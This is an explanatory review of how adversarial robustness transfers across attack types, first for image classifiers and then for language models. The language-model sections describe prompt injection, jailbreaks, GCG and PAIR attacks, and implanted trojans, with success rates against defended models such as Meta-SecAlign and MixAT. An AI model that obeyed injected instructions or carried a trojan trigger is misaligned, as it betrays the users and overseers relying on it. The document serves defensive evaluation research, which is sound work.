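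One way to save computation is to train on only l1 and l-infinity attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) cites earlier work showing that robustness to these two can also cover the l2 attacks between them. For a linear model, the square of the weights' l2 length is at most the sum of their absolute values times the largest of them. Robustness at budgets ε₁ and ε∞ therefore guarantees robustness to l2 changes up to

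$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

With an l1 budget of 12 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula gives 0.61, which covers an l2 budget of 0.5. But *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on weight statistics to multi-norm training, tests an l2 budget of 1.5 alongside those two. Its other setting uses budgets of 12 for l1, 2/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, and there the formula gives only 0.31. In both settings, even a linear model could resist the l1 and l-infinity attacks and still fail under l2, so the tester has to run all three.

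Union accuracy has continued to improve. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised subnetworks, and another part of the model chooses how to use them for each image. Its union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two competing methods. On ImageNet-100 it reaches 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%. The gains over the better competing method are modest, at about two points, and their importance depends on how much each method's results vary between seeds. The ImageNet-100 network classifies 73.58% of clean images correctly, but an attacker who can choose among the three norms still defeats it on nearly half of those images.

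Networks at the top of robustness rankings may be much weaker against attacks outside their usual norm. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case accuracy over several norms on leading CIFAR-10 models, though it is a single-author preprint and the exact figure needs confirmation. It also cites *MultiRobustBench*, a 2023 study of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A worst case over so many attacks and strengths depends heavily on the strongest one included, which is another reason to show the full matrix of results.

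The main change since 2019 is in how developers respond to poor transfer. They can now train for several norms with less computation, or update a network as new attacks appear, using the method in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Neither approach makes robustness to one kind of attack carry over fully to an unseen kind.

### Two readings of partial transfer

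Robustness may partially transfer to other attacks because adversarial training teaches a network to use features that are more stable in general, such as overall shape instead of fine texture. Or training may fit the network to the set of input changes used in training, which would help somewhat against other sets that overlap with it.

Transfer between l2 and l-infinity attacks can't distinguish these explanations, because both allow faint changes spread over the whole image. Attacks that alter the image in quite different ways are more informative. Kaufmann and colleagues found that l-infinity training raised ResNet-50 accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% under the snow attack and from 0.4% to 14.4% under an attack that shifts colours within horizontal bands. Neither attack looks much like faint noise, so these gains favour the explanation that training produces more stable features. But the same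 network had 0.7% accuracy under the kaleidoscope attack, so any general stability gave it almost no protection there.

Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) offer weaker support for stable features in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and adapted them to CIFAR-10. Features from PGD training kept more of their robustness than features from FGSM training, but only under attacks computed on another network. Under direct attacks, both sets of features kept about the same proportion of their robustness.

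The harm from elastic training favours the second explanation, as does the need to train on fog to resist fog. The threshold filters on MNIST are clearer evidence, because they block small changes to every pixel but not a large change to a single pixel. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that two kinds of robustness can require different features, so a feature that is stable under one attack may not be stable under another.

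Results on random distortions are harder to interpret. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) found that l-infinity training lowered accuracy on images with random distortions such as blur and occlusion, while training on random elastic, wave or occlusion distortions helped even against adversarial examples. But they chose the adversarial budget based on how much accuracy an ordinary network lost, so the attack was probably very weak. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on four of their five datasets, which may explain the lower accuracy on distorted images without any greater sensitivity to distortion. Kang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that training at small budgets helped against common corruptions while training at large budgets often hurt.

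The results suggest that adversarial training provides some general robustness, but that most of the robustness is specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. The l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 has 38.9% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and averages 10.0% under the eight kinds of attack absent from training. The attack budgets are not calibrated against each other, so these accuracies are only roughly comparable.

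### Judging a defence by its own claim

A developer who claims robustness to l-infinity changes of 8/255 can correctly object that the other columns are irrelevant to that claim, because low accuracy under fog doesn't show whether the l-infinity figure is right. A fair report gives the result for the claimed threat model separately instead of averaging it with the others.

The other columns matter to users who need to know whether the defence will help against attackers who ignore the stated limit. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. These advertisers have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. A developer who presents the defence as protection for a deployed system is claiming robustness beyond the l-infinity ball, so the tester should examine it there.

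The attacks in these columns count as unseen only if the developer did not use them to train the network or choose its settings. If the developer adds snow to the training attacks, for example, the snow column then measures robustness to an attack the network was trained on, and the tester needs a new attack to measure transfer.

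## The same test on language models

Language models can fail this kind of test as badly as FGSM-trained image classifiers do. Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. Its developers reported that prewritten attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) reports success rates above 95% for the strongest adaptive attacks, which search for text that works against the particular model.

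### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD has no direct equivalent for text because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token slightly. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the most harmful change to those numbers. But the changed numbers usually match no real token, so the attacker has to search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens.

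Searching for attacks on a language model takes a lot of computation. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common attack, uses gradients to suggest token replacements and then tries them on the model. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that running GCG on 240 harmful requests would take six days on one A100 graphics processor, or 36 minutes per request. Adversarial training takes even more computation because it needs new attacks throughout training.

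Text also has no agreed limit on how far an attack may change it, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers instead restrict what the attacker may write and where, for example by allowing only a few tokens after the prompt or a rephrasing of the request. They also have to check that the attack doesn't change the correct answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) designed two of their tasks so that added text could not change the answer, and checked samples from the others by hand.

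When the attacker may only add a suffix, the suffix's length can serve as the attack budget. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), work from 2025 found that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length. This budget does not apply to an attacker who rephrases the request.

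### Success rate at a stated cost

Studies of language models usually report the attack success rate. For a classifier, this is the share of correctly classified inputs that it gets wrong under attack. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. For a chatbot, success usually means getting an answer to a harmful request that the model should refuse. Another language model often judges the answers, so its mistakes affect the reported rate.

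For language models, the equivalent of adding PGD steps is running more search iterations, making more attempts or trying more candidate texts. These units are hard to compare, because one GCG iteration takes far more computation than one try with random tokens. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures attacks in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations they perform. The total includes the target model's forward and backward passes and the computation used by the judge and any second model that writes the attacks. Unlike running time, it does not depend on the hardware.

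For a model with N parameters that processes D tokens, Howe and colleagues use these approximations:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2ND, \qquad C_{\text{backward}} \approx 4ND, \qquad C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6ND_{\text{pretraining}}$$

Howe and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models each pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. For a Pythia model of any size, one forward and one backward pass over 300 tokens take about a billionth of the pretraining compute. Attacks on small and large models can therefore be compared by the fraction of pretraining compute they use. This ratio also helped the team correct a bug that had undercounted the FLOPs for their largest model. For Qwen2.5, another model family, they had to estimate the amount of pretraining data, so those fractions are less certain.

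They model the relation between the success rate ρ and attack compute κ as

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 10% success rate to 53%. This curve keeps rising with more compute, whereas the success rate of PGD on an image classifier usually levels off. Reports should therefore state the compute budget behind a success rate, and preferably give results at several budgets.

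The number of answers the attacker may request also matters. *MixAT* reports that drawing ten answers per prompt at higher temperatures, which make word choice more random, barely changed the average success rate but raised the chance that at least one answer was harmful.

### FAR AI's study of Pythia classifiers

Howe and colleagues, mainly at the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, turned Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. For the first version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024), they fine-tuned each model with three seeds and plotted the median attack success rate with the full range, which together show all three results.

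They also varied the pretraining checkpoint, using checkpoints from the last 10% of pretraining. This changed robustness more than varying the fine-tuning seed did, and at least about as much as a tenfold change in model size. Running three fine-tuning seeds from the same pretrained weights therefore misses a large source of variation.

The latest version, published at the ICML conference in 2025, uses at least three seeds for its main classification results and adds Qwen2.5 models. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, ten iterations of GCG had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest, but on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

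In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG iterations during training because a fixed attack rarely succeeded in later rounds. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and more training brought it below 5%.

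They then tested the Pythia networks against stronger and different attacks:

| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, 8 to 64 iterations | GCG suffix, 128 iterations | Robustness carried over at every model size |
| GCG suffix | BEAST, a weaker attack that uses no gradients | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG suffix | GCG text inserted 90% of the way through the prompt | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or levelled off |
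| GCG suffix | GCG text at the start of the prompt | No size kept its robustness reliably |
| Random tokens | GCG suffix | Success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; large models gained less |

Only the 128-iteration test shows robustness to a stronger version of the training attack. Moving the attack to the start of the prompt undid much of the protection, even though the search method stayed the same. Howe and colleagues ran the test with the moved attack on only one seed because it took so much compute, but the protection failed at every model size, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the result.

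The result for random tokens reverses the one in the 2024 version, where the GCG success rate fell below 25% within four training rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters but stayed near 70% or higher for smaller ones. Howe and colleagues suggested that transfer might emerge with scale. But they tested with 10 GCG iterations, compared with 128 in the later version, so the large models' apparent robustness may partly reflect a weak test. The later version also trained small models for many more rounds, up to 250 compared with 5 for the largest, to keep total compute similar.

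On spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. That training took 0.001% of pretraining compute, ten times what the attacker used on a single email. Further training favoured the attacker, though, because when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Attacks took relatively more compute on larger models, which could eventually favour defenders, but only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

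### Latent adversarial training

Some defences avoid the search over tokens by attacking the numbers inside the network. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a layer's activations, the values it passes to the next layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write its aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

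Here f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and g is the rest. Activations are continuous, so PGD can search them as it searches pixels. A real attacker controls only the input, but any harmful input must act through these activations. Training against harmful activations may therefore protect against inputs that nobody has found yet. The search can also reach activations that no input produces, so some of the training may defend against attacks that can't happen.

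Casper and colleagues implanted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data using either latent adversarial training (LAT), ordinary adversarial training, or random changes to the activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings. None of the fine-tuning used the trojans or the attacks in the final test.

The results were strongest on images. Casper and colleagues measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance. Across 18 unseen ImageNet attacks, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was only 1.1% on unseen adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% on trojans.

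In text generation, LAT removed trojans from Llama-2-7B-chat better than ordinary adversarial training did when fine-tuning used one dataset, but removed the same trojans less well when it used another. With some settings, each of the three methods made a trojan harder to remove.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer to perturb for its high clean and robust performance. If they measured robustness with the final test attacks, those attacks were not fully unseen. The trade-off curves also keep only the best checkpoints from runs with different perturbation sizes, so they do not show how much ordinary runs vary between seeds. The study did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse.

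### Training on one text attack and testing on others

*MixAT* does test jailbreaks. It compares several versions of Zephyr-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters, on 40 harmful requests. These are attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better:

| Trained against | Rephrasing | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
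| No adversarial training | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GCG | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| Rephrasing | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Changes to embeddings | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Rephrasing and embeddings (MixAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with GCG added | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The last column shows the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, including some attacks not shown in the table. Training on GCG stopped GCG completely, but at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Training on both rephrasing and changes to embeddings gave much broader protection. Adding GCG to that combination helped further but made training take nearly eight times as long.

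Even the transfer of robustness from GCG to PAIR depended on which requests were tested. On 40 harmful requests from another dataset, PAIR succeeded against the GCG-trained model 87.5% of the time instead of 7.5%. The number of requests matters too. Excluding GCG, no attack in the comparison succeeded against MixAT on the original 40 requests, but at least one succeeded on 6.7% of a larger set of 240.

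*MixAT* repeats its training with three seeds on Zephyr-7B. In each run, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests. But the three networks answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the seed affected usefulness far more than the measured robustness.

Repeating the attacks made a much larger difference for the network trained on embedding changes than it does for ordinary robust image classifiers. In three repeats, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. An attacker who combined the three repeats would succeed on at least 70%, so the average of 55% understates the risk.

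*MixAT* does not repeat training in this way for the competing methods, but it compares a released Llama3-8B model, trained with a later form of LAT, to its own attempt to reproduce that model. For the released model, 40.0% of requests had at least one successful attack, compared with 67.5% for the reproduction. The seed or a difference in the training settings could explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues apply the test to prompt injection. They train a model with a new loss on the strongest attacks PAIR finds within a search budget of 240. They then test it against three other adaptive attacks. Two use search, and the third uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write attacks. The highest success rate against their model was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks when given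 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

Gaps this large are unlikely to come from ordinary variation between training seeds, but Chen and colleagues do not report how much their headline figures vary across seeds. Their main threat model also excludes attackers who can read the model's weights, so the 13.3% does not cover gradient attacks.

### What carries over from images

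Much of the procedure for image classifiers still works, but several parts have no accepted equivalent:

| Image classifiers | Language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Performance on ordinary tasks and needless refusals | Carries over |
| Worst attack for each image | At least one successful attack on each request | Carries over |
| Several training seeds | Several fine-tuning seeds | Carries over, but leaves out variation from pretraining |
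| More PGD steps | More iterations, attempts or FLOPs | Usable, with no standard budget |
| A limit on pixel changes | Rules about what the attacker may write | No common distance |
| AutoAttack | A different set of attacks in each study | No accepted standard |

The check for gradient masking is also harder to interpret. For Llama3-8B trained on embedding changes, *MixAT* reports a success rate of 7.5% for GCG and 70.0% for PAIR, which uses no gradients. On an image classifier, this gap would suggest masking, but GCG only adds a suffix while PAIR rewrites the whole request, so PAIR may do better because it has more freedom. To check for masking, the tester needs a gradient-free attack limited to the same suffix.
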